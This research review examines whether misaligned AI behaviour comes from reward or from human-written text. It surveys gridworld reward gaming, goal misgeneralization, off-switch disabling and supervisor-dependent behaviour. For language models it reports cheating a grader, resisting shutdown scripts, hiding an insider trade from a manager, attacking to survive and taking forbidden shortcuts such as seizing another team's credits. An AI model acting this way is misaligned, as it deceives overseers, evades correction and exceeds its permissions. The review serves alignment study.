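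In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small version of the boat race and several other tests. Each test had a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. They trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, which learn by different rules. In the boat race, both moved back and forth over the same tile instead of going round the track. In another test, the reward depended on how many tomato plants looked watered, and stepping onto a bucket tile made all of them look watered. Both agents learned to use the bucket and let the plants dry out.

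The best-known recent cases involve language models. In 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated when asked to write a faster program. Its code searched the computer's memory for the answer the grading software had already calculated, and returned it.

The boat shows that an agent can learn to exploit a reward without seeing examples of cheating. But the boat had no information about what its designers intended, so it couldn't distinguish a loophole from a clever strategy. A language model usually has enough information to tell the difference. The gridworld results therefore explain why training might reward such behaviour, but not why a model that can recognise cheating would still do it.

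### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment behind Krakovna and Kramar's CoinRun example. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

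The agent sometimes hit the coin on the way, which makes success rates misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

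In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent's behavior resembled hoarding. The agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward. Without seeing any human text, it had learned to keep collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest.

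Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) bears on this assumption by testing which goals agents learn. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Most of the agents then had a second round of training, usually with a different object. Each agent was tested on 276 pairs of objects, including some with shapes and colours it had never seen, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

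The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object was more popular in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour did. Preferences from the first round of training often lasted through the second, and reversing the order of the two rounds could change the final preferences considerably.

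The goals agents learn in training are therefore not random, at least in these mazes. But the pattern may not be easy to extend to other agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so in that case colour mattered more than shape.

Training methods can also reduce the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared ordinary training on random levels with methods that favour levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. If levels with the coin in an unusual place are rare, ignoring the coin there hardly affects the average score but produces high regret on those levels. The regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

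Thorstad objects that many examples of such errors rely on very simple systems. A language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake, and its training covers far more situations than theirs. The CoinRun results support the point about varied training. They don't show that a model able to explain the right goal will pursue it, because the CoinRun agent couldn't explain anything.

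### Disabling an off-switch

Leike and colleagues also tested whether agents would interfere with being switched off. In their off-switch task, an agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button on a longer route disables this interruption.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the lengths of the two routes as 8 and 12 steps, from which the incentive follows:

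| Route | If not interrupted | If interrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 8 steps | 50 − 8 = 42 | −100 | −29 |
| Via the button, 12 steps | 50 − 12 = 38 | Cannot happen | 38 |

Pressing the button lowers the score by 4 points when there would have been no interruption, but raises the average score by 67 points. The agents also discounted later rewards slightly, which changes these numbers but not which route is better. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow took the direct route without preventing the interruptions.

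The difference comes from how the two agents learn. A2C is an on-policy method, so it evaluates its behaviour by the rewards that follow. Many of its attempts at the direct route ended in an interruption and a large loss, so training made that route less likely.

Rainbow is an off-policy method based on Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and moves that estimate towards

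*r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The estimate therefore assumes that the agent will choose the best action next, whatever it really does. On the interruption tile, the best action is "left", but during an interruption the environment replaces it with "up", which leads into a wall. Rainbow records that "up" achieved nothing. Its estimate for "left" remains high because that estimate comes only from the times when the agent really went left.

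This works only if Rainbow records the action that actually happened. If it recorded "left" during interruptions, it would learn that going left often fails, and the tile would look worse. Leike and colleagues had to change their program slightly so that it recorded the correct action.

Some learners in this task therefore come to avoid the off-switch and others don't, even when the reward is the same. A2C was interrupted many times and learned from the lost reward, so it didn't have to reason about shutdown. The theorem about shutdown, by contrast, concerns an agent that faces the option of being shut down for the first time.

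The closest counterpart in language models is a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes. Thirteen models solved a series of mathematics problems and were told partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to continue in 88 to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told exactly how to comply.

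Like A2C, these models faced an interruption that would keep them from finishing a task. This similarity doesn't show that they resisted for the same reason. The effect of rewording the instructions suggests that some of the models' resistance came from how they interpreted conflicting instructions, whereas an agent with no language can't respond to a clearer instruction.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

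If a reward can make an agent avoid shutdown, a different reward might prevent that behavior. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) put agents in a small grid with coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, an agent shuts down after four steps unless it presses the button, which gives it four more steps and puts a more valuable coin within reach. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time.

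The researchers wanted agents to have no preference between a short run and a long one, but still to collect as much as possible in whichever they chose. They had each agent play the same grid many times in a row, without any memory of earlier runs, and made the reward for a coin of value *c*

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) · *c*/*m*

*i* is the number of the current run, and *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length. *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. The constant λ was 0.9.

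Suppose an agent with two possible run lengths has chosen the long run twice and is starting its third run. Another long run has an exponent of 2 − 1 = 1 and multiplies the reward by 0.9. A short run has an exponent of 0 − 1 = −1 and multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent does best by varying the length, but it can't alternate on purpose because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose at random.

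The trained agents pressed the button about half the time. The researchers measured neutrality as the entropy of the choice of length, which is at most 1 bit for two lengths. Neutrality averaged 0.99 for these agents and 0.20 for the ordinary ones. The learning rule also mattered, because standard versions of Q-learning can't learn to choose at random. The researchers therefore used a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

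In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with neural networks and tested them in grids the networks had not trained on. Neutrality was 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another, compared with 0.00 for agents with an ordinary reward. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the run length they chose, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the agents with an ordinary reward.

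That measure favours neutral agents because it ignores coins an agent could have reached by choosing a longer run. Thorstad points out that if the longer run offers a thousand coins and the shorter one offers one, a perfectly neutral agent still chooses the shorter run half the time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They expect more advanced agents to behave as if they could not affect when shutdown occurs, and so to work normally without giving anything up to prevent it. But they have not tested this in their gridworld agents.

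*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later summary of this work, reports some evidence from a test in which language models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened. Training with the new reward lowered the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Changing the reward can therefore weaken the tendency even in models trained on a great deal of human text, though it did not remove it.

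### Bluffing in poker and Stratego

Bluffing pays in any game where players have hidden information and opposed interests. Suppose a poker player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and bets $100 into a pot of $100. An opponent who calls the bet wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 against the strong hand. If a fraction *b* of the bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when

200*b* = 100(1 − *b*), so *b* = 1/3

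If a player never bluffs, the opponent has a reason to fold every time, which reduces what strong hands earn, but if the player bluffs more than a third of the time, the opponent has a reason to call every time. Good play in this simplified game therefore requires bluffing at a particular rate, regardless of the players' views on honesty.

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), learned to bluff through self-play. It beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold'em without training on human games. Before it acts, it calculates how it would play every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't reveal which one it has.

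In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained an agent called DeepNash to play it through self-play, without human games (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players. In one game, it chased a strong piece with a weak one, as if the weak piece were its strongest. The opponent tried to trap the weak piece with the Spy, the only piece that can defeat the strongest piece by attacking it, and lost the Spy.

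*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a newer system that plays better still. It also learned from scratch, and cost a few thousand dollars to train. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom another leading player calls the best in Stratego's history, Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. It also beat three top players at Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side that requires more bluffing.

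Ataraxos has a separate network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. DeepNash has no built-in way to estimate them, but it could still learn to bluff because moves that happened to mislead opponents led to more wins. Neither system has an explicit model of what the opponent believes.

This is strong evidence that misleading behaviour can arise without human examples, but much weaker evidence that lying to a developer can. The rules of poker and Stratego allow bluffing, players expect it, and the reward depends on beating the opponent. To deceive a developer, an agent would need to recognise that someone outside the task is judging it, work out what that person knows, and have something to gain from a false belief. It might also have to make a false statement, whereas DeepNash only moved a piece.

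In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played a share trader, made a trade based on inside information, and often hid the reason from its manager. The manager had forbidden such trades, so the concealment was not part of an agreed game. But GPT-4 was trained on many accounts of people covering up what they had done, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the concealment came from that training and how much from the pressure of the task.

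### Scarcity and aggression

Agents can also learn to cooperate or fight. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). A sequential social dilemma is a game of many moves in which each player can gain at the others' expense, but all do badly if everyone tries. In their game Gathering, two agents collected apples, which grew back after a delay. Either agent could also fire a beam that earned no reward itself, but two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while.

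When apples grew back quickly, the agents mostly ignored each other. When they grew back slowly, the agents fired much more often, because removing the rival left more apples for the one that remained. The agents had no examples of conflict to copy, and the researchers had not rewarded aggression directly.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted prey and got a larger reward if both were close by when one of them caught it. The agents became more cooperative as the bonus for hunting together increased. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, where the harder skill to learn was aiming the beam, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where it was coordinating with a partner. Larger networks therefore made agents better at whichever difficult strategy was rewarded, rather than more aggressive in general.

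The results depend on what the designers put in the game. The agents in Gathering could not have attacked each other without a beam, however scarce the apples were. Language models face a similar conflict in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), where Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of models share resources such as a simulated lake of fish. Most of the models took too much, and the stock collapsed. Their behavior is harder to attribute to the incentives alone, because people have written a great deal about selfishness and overfishing.

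### Tool use in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost one when any was visible. The seekers had the opposite reward, and neither team earned anything for touching an object.

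At first the seekers chased the hiders. Then the hiders learned to block the doorways with boxes locked in place. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with a ramp, and the hiders began locking the ramps away before the seekers could move. Later, the seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had not expected this to be possible, but it worked because the simulator let an agent move itself while standing on a box, and the box moved with it.

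Each team's progress created a new problem for the other, so the agents kept learning long after the basic game had become easy. The designers supplied the tools and the ability to grab and lock objects, but the agents discovered how to use the tools. Their habit of securing objects before a rival could use them looks like a simple form of competition for resources.

In the hide-and-seek game, hiders locked up ramps because seekers could use them to get in. The experiment did not test whether hiders would also collect objects that had no use in the game, so habits like this are not necessarily evidence of a general desire for power.

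### Traits that need a model of the trainer

None of these agents had any information about the people who trained them. They received the reward as a number and had no way to learn that someone had chosen it, might change it or could be mistaken about their behaviour. An agent in this position can't flatter its trainer, hide its goals from an overseer or realise that it is being tested.

One of Leike and colleagues' tasks comes close to the last of these. A supervisor was present in half of the episodes, and a signal showed the agent when. The agent could take a short cut, which lost it 30 points if the supervisor was present and nothing otherwise. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the short cut only when the supervisor was absent. An agent can therefore learn to behave differently under supervision from a visible signal and a reward that depends on it, without human text or any understanding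 of what a supervisor is. To recognise a test without such a signal, a language model has to infer it from clues, such as an unrealistic scenario.

The table includes the traits that these agents could not have shown.

| Disposition | Seen without human text? | What rewarded it | Closest counterpart in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed reward | Yes, in boat and tomato tasks | Points for targets, or for plants that looked watered | o3 returning the grader's own answer |
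| Pursuing the wrong goal competently | Yes, in CoinRun and the key game | The wrong goal earned as much as the right one in training | Disputed; Thorstad expects it to be less likely |
| Disabling an off-switch | Yes in A2C, no in Rainbow | Reaching the goal without interruption | o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoiding a shutdown script |
| Misleading an opponent | Yes, in poker and Stratego | Winning | GPT-4 hiding the reason for a trade |
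| Aggression when resources are scarce | Yes, in Gathering | More apples for the remaining agent | Overfishing a shared lake |
| Using tools | Yes, in hide-and-seek | Staying hidden or finding the hiders | Writing and running programs to complete a task |
| Behaving differently under supervision | Yes, with a visible signal | A penalty only when the supervisor was present | Behaving differently after recognising a test |
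| Sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) | Not testable in these agents | No one to please | Agreeing with a user's mistake |
| Deceiving an overseer about one's goals | Not testable in these agents | No overseer with beliefs to change | Pretending to share a developer's aims |

The last two rows leave open whether sycophancy and strategic deception need human text. A chess program has no one to flatter, so its lack of sycophancy is weak evidence. A negative result means little when the system lacks an ability that the trait requires, as with the weak game agent that failed to guard its off-switch because it couldn't plan. These experiments also haven't shown that either trait would appear as soon as an agent could model its trainer.

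Researchers could narrow the gap by adding an evaluator to a game. The evaluator would be a simple program that observes only part of what the agent does, estimates how well the task went, and awards points based on that estimate. An agent trained without human text could then learn either to do the task or to make the evaluator overestimate its performance. The tomato task is already a crude version of this, except that the agent makes its own sensors give false readings.

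To show more than ordinary reward exploitation, the agent would have to adapt to what the evaluator had seen. If it damaged something and hid the damage only when the evaluator had not yet looked, and did the same with new evaluators that observed different parts of the room, that would be evidence that it tracked another system's information. If it never hid anything, the researchers would first need to check whether it could predict what the evaluator had seen, perhaps by rewarding it for correct predictions in a separate game.

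## How much of a language model's misaligned behaviour comes from what people have written?

An agent trained from scratch in a game can learn to disable an off-switch because doing so earns more reward. A language model might do so for the same reason, or because its training data contained many stories about machines that resist their makers. Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data to measure how it changes a model's alignment prior. This is the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour the model draws on before developers train it as an assistant.

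### The alignment pretraining experiment

Each of the four main models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. The second set included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the format of the test.

The researchers trained one model on this data unfiltered and another on a version from which they had removed text about AI, using a list of search terms. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "RLHF", were enough to remove a document. Others counted only in combination. For example, the filter removed a document that mentioned a robot if it also contained a word like "kills" or "manipulates". The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 sample documents about AI misalignment or about intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people, and they accepted that it would also remove many harmless documents.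 One of these was a podcast transcript whose guest said that humans would always be at war with an equally intelligent species. The filter removed 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the later data, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace what was removed.

The other two models trained on the ordinary data plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The researchers drew the topics for these documents from their test, whose 4,174 questions Claude Opus 4.5 had written from essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor either follow the developers' goals or only appear to, while staying loyal to the AI's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions that came from essays and podcasts, other language models wrote thousands of news reports, research papers, plot summaries and other documents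 about an AI in a similar situation. The AI behaved well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other. The researchers had no documents written for the 1,503 textbook questions, so that they could test whether the effect would spread to them.

The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It includes another model that was trained on the negative documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end. In post-training, every model was trained on about two million example conversations and then on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

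| Text about AI in the training data | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Negative documents at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

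Of the changes made throughout training, adding positive documents had by far the largest effect, and most of that effect remained after post-training. The figure for the main questions rose slightly, from 9% to 13%, possibly because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests rather than about an AI's own ambitions.

Including the negative documents throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices on the main questions by six points and left the held-out rate unchanged. After post-training, however, that model chose the misaligned action less often than either the model with ordinary data or the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they did not test this. The model's rate had also dropped sharply at the start of the second batch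 of data, although the share of negative documents had not changed, and they have no clear explanation for the drop. They trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the results.

### Guessing, and the text that the filter left behind

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% may reflect confusion more than a bad disposition. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which would have pulled its rate towards 50%. Part of the fall from 45% to 31% may therefore come from the filtered model's weaker position bias. But guessing can't explain rates of 74% or 9%. The questions also seem clear enough for a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the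 time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

On a personality test, however, the filtered model gave more manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic answers than the unfiltered one, which brought it closer to random guessing. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. Such ignorance would also have pushed its rate on the safety questions up towards 50%, but that rate fell.

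Changing the prompt gives better evidence that models inherit some misaligned behaviour from text about AI. After post-training, adding "You are an AI assistant" to the prompt raised the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned answers on the held-out questions from 29% to 39%, but the filtered model's only from 25% to 26%. The added sentence therefore mainly affected the model whose training data had contained a lot about AI. But in Llama-2, an older model tested for comparison, it lowered the rate from 43% to 26%, perhaps because post-training had taught Llama-2 to associate the words "AI assistant" with good behaviour.

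The filter did not remove memoirs of ambitious politicians, novels about fraud, or nearly everything that people have written about not wanting to die. Any of these could explain the misaligned choices the filtered model still makes. A company founder choosing an heir might well pretend to follow the board's wishes while picking someone loyal, as the AI does in the question about the successor. Filtering out human ambition and deceit would remove much of history and literature from the data.

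There is some evidence that such text matters. Tice and colleagues trained their models further on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model misaligned in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four main models became misaligned in this way, whatever their data had contained about AI. When the researchers asked the filtered model about gender roles after its training on bad medical advice, it answered that men should hold most of the decision-making power. People have been writing that for centuries, so a model can learn it without reading anything about AI.

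### The same documents in a larger model

In this experiment, models chose between two described actions. Their choices don't show what they would do with real tools on a long task, and Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for such tests. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading developers now use heavily.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to fill both gaps. The researchers started with a model that had finished its initial training on text and was about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents and another on 230,000 of the negative ones, and gave a third copy neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, without any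 safety training.

The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences were smaller. In chatbot conversations, the positive and negative documents mostly had similar effects. The model trained on positive documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the model trained on negative documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment at all may matter more than how the AI in those documents behaves.

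Tests of agents, including tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible programming tasks, showed no significant difference on average. The models improved on nearly all the conversation tests during reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers.

This is evidence against a strong version of the inheritance explanation, in which a model behaves like the AI systems in its training data. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary human text, which was the same for all three copies. The documents were also added late in training and totalled only 340 million tokens, so adding more of them, or adding them earlier, might have had a more lasting effect.

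### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation of why text about AI should affect a language model's behaviour. Their persona selection model holds that post-training selects the Assistant from the characters that a network has learned to simulate. If so, a training example teaches a particular answer and is also evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

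In its strictest form, this is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) · P(answer | character)

Suppose a model gives 95% of its weight to a helpful programmer and 5% to a malicious one. The helpful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs and the malicious one in 50%. If a training example contains a security hole that nobody asked for, multiplying each weight by the chance of a hole gives 0.0095 and 0.025, so the malicious programmer's share rises to about 72%. If the user had asked for the hole, say for a class on security, both programmers would have supplied it and the shares would have stayed at 95% and 5%.

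These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't requested have expressed a wish to harm people, but this mostly doesn't happen when the training prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature controlling this kind of misalignment. The feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening or suppressing it changed how often the model misbehaved. Because the experiment showed that the feature affects behaviour, it is stronger evidence that the misbehaviour comes from human text than a resemblance between the model's answers and a villain's.

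The persona selection model predicts that dangerous behaviour will come from motives people would recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. If the model is right, the network should also represent an assistant's deception much as it represents deception by people in its training text, which would help researchers detect it. Traits that are rare in human writing, such as comfort with being switched off, should be hard to produce unless developers add examples of them.

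Marks and colleagues cite the alignment pretraining experiment as support for the persona selection model, saying that descriptions of malign AI led to a more malign assistant. That is true of the models trained on the descriptions late, but the model trained on them throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary data. The persona selection model doesn't predict this, unless a character is easier to reject during post-training when the network represents it clearly.

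The theory is also hard to refute. When an assistant does something no person would do, such as insisting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute it to the network simulating the character badly. They may be right, but this explanation would cover almost any strange behaviour.

### Goals outside the persona

Even if the Assistant is a character built from human text, the network that simulates it might have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it runs the character much as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own.

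An intermediate case is a network that has learned only how to choose among characters. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

A similar process could produce deception. A network might be able to simulate both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's answer would be sincere, so a researcher looking for signs of a lying character would find none.

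Marks and colleagues found one effect that seems to extend beyond the Assistant's own words. They wrote a message from a user who would flip a coin and ask for a probability calculation if it came up heads, or for help with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of this test, it tended to favour the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The same network before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so the preference came from post-training. But the preference could belong to the network itself, or it could be the Assistant's preference affecting the text of the user's message.

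If reinforcement learning created a goal that belonged to none of the characters the model plays, that goal would be unlike anything inherited from stories, and better stories might not remove it. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give such goals more opportunity to form. They add that developers substantially increased post-training in 2025, but the persona selection model did not become noticeably worse at predicting what assistants do.

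### Survival in a simulated world

Language models may learn self-preservation from stories about machines or from human writing about staying alive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, attribute it to human writing about staying alive. They had language models control agents on a grid. The agents used energy whether they moved or stayed still, and died when they ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

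In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83%. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area and warned them that stepping on the poison would kill them. GPT-4o obeyed 33% of the time, compared with 100% when the route was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, even when the route was poisoned.

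Nearly all the rates in these two tests are multiples of a sixth, so each may come from only six trials. Another possible explanation for the poison test is that agents stayed out because they concluded that they could not reach the treasure. Agents that obeyed got less than half as far as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them.

Masumori and Ikegami argue that models pick up survival habits from human text, which is full of reasoning shaped by evolution. But they did not vary the text, and all eight models had learned from a great deal of it. Nobody had rewarded these models for gathering energy in this world, which slightly favours the explanation. GPT-4o attacked without the many rounds of practice in which the game agents had learned to fight over apples. The tendency must have come from its earlier training, but that included post-training as well as human text.

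Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. Another possible explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that GPT-4o wrote a desperate character in response to the original prompt and someone playing a game once the sentence was added. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the extra sentence, so neither explanation fits every model.

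### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The best-known evidence of self-preservation in language models comes from a mathematics test in which asking for the next problem triggers a shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of this test. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. A simple drive to survive would not obviously explain this difference.

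In a Google DeepMind follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that much of the resistance to shutdown came from conflicting instructions. The model hadn't been told whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. The researchers changed the instructions and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

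| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if it comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, where complying meant immediately asking for the next problem. The researchers counted anything else as a failure, including handing in its answers early or saving its work, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. In a third of the failures, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

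The threat of being wiped is the most informative part of this experiment, because a model that had learned a fear of death from human writing should have resisted more when it faced permanent replacement. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all complied every time. However, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) found that firmer instructions reduced resistance but didn't end it, even when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind's team tried those instructions and confirmed that they worked less well than its own wording. The team accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain, and says the test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

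A commenter on the post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. The commenter argued that a clear instruction stops the behaviour only because current models prioritise following instructions over finishing the task, and that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A reply distinguished between reasoning that shutdown would prevent a particular task and a general tendency, developed during training, to stay on. The experiment fits the task-specific reasoning and provides little evidence of a general tendency.

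These results are stronger evidence against models inheriting a fear of death from human text than for any particular origin of their other misaligned behaviour. A drive to finish tasks, for example, could come from training or from human text, because developers reward models for finishing tasks and people write admiringly about those who finish what they start. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation in models up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible", their term for positive findings whose tests have serious limitations.

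### Shortcuts when the official route is blocked

Later tests have tried to avoid both unclear instructions and dramatic scenarios. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and in most versions the rules forbade the shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of credits. The agent could scale the service down and request more credits, or take them from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included disabling a control that would shut down the agent's machine.

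The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The researchers also varied the conditions one at a time:

- When they blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, its use rose from 4 to 37 of 210 runs.
- When the rules permitted the shortcut but it was no longer useful, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was both permitted and useful.
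- Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and adding existential language lowered the rate by half a point.

The models therefore responded to whether the shortcut would help, as the instrumental argument predicts, and not to how dramatic the situation sounded. If they had been copying stories in which a machine fights for its existence, dramatic language should have had more effect. But they could still have been copying people. In most of the cases, the models tried the official route first. When that route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would "reconcile the transfer" later, much as an employee under pressure might. The experiment shows what triggers the behaviour, but not whether models learned it from reward or from accounts of people bending rules at work.

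Differences between the models are better evidence of where this behaviour comes from. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none in 168 runs each. The models probably learned from much of the same internet text, so the difference more likely comes from post-training, which includes both reward and human-written examples. All of the models may get their tendency to take shortcuts from human text, but that text doesn't determine how often they take them.

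### Separating text from reward

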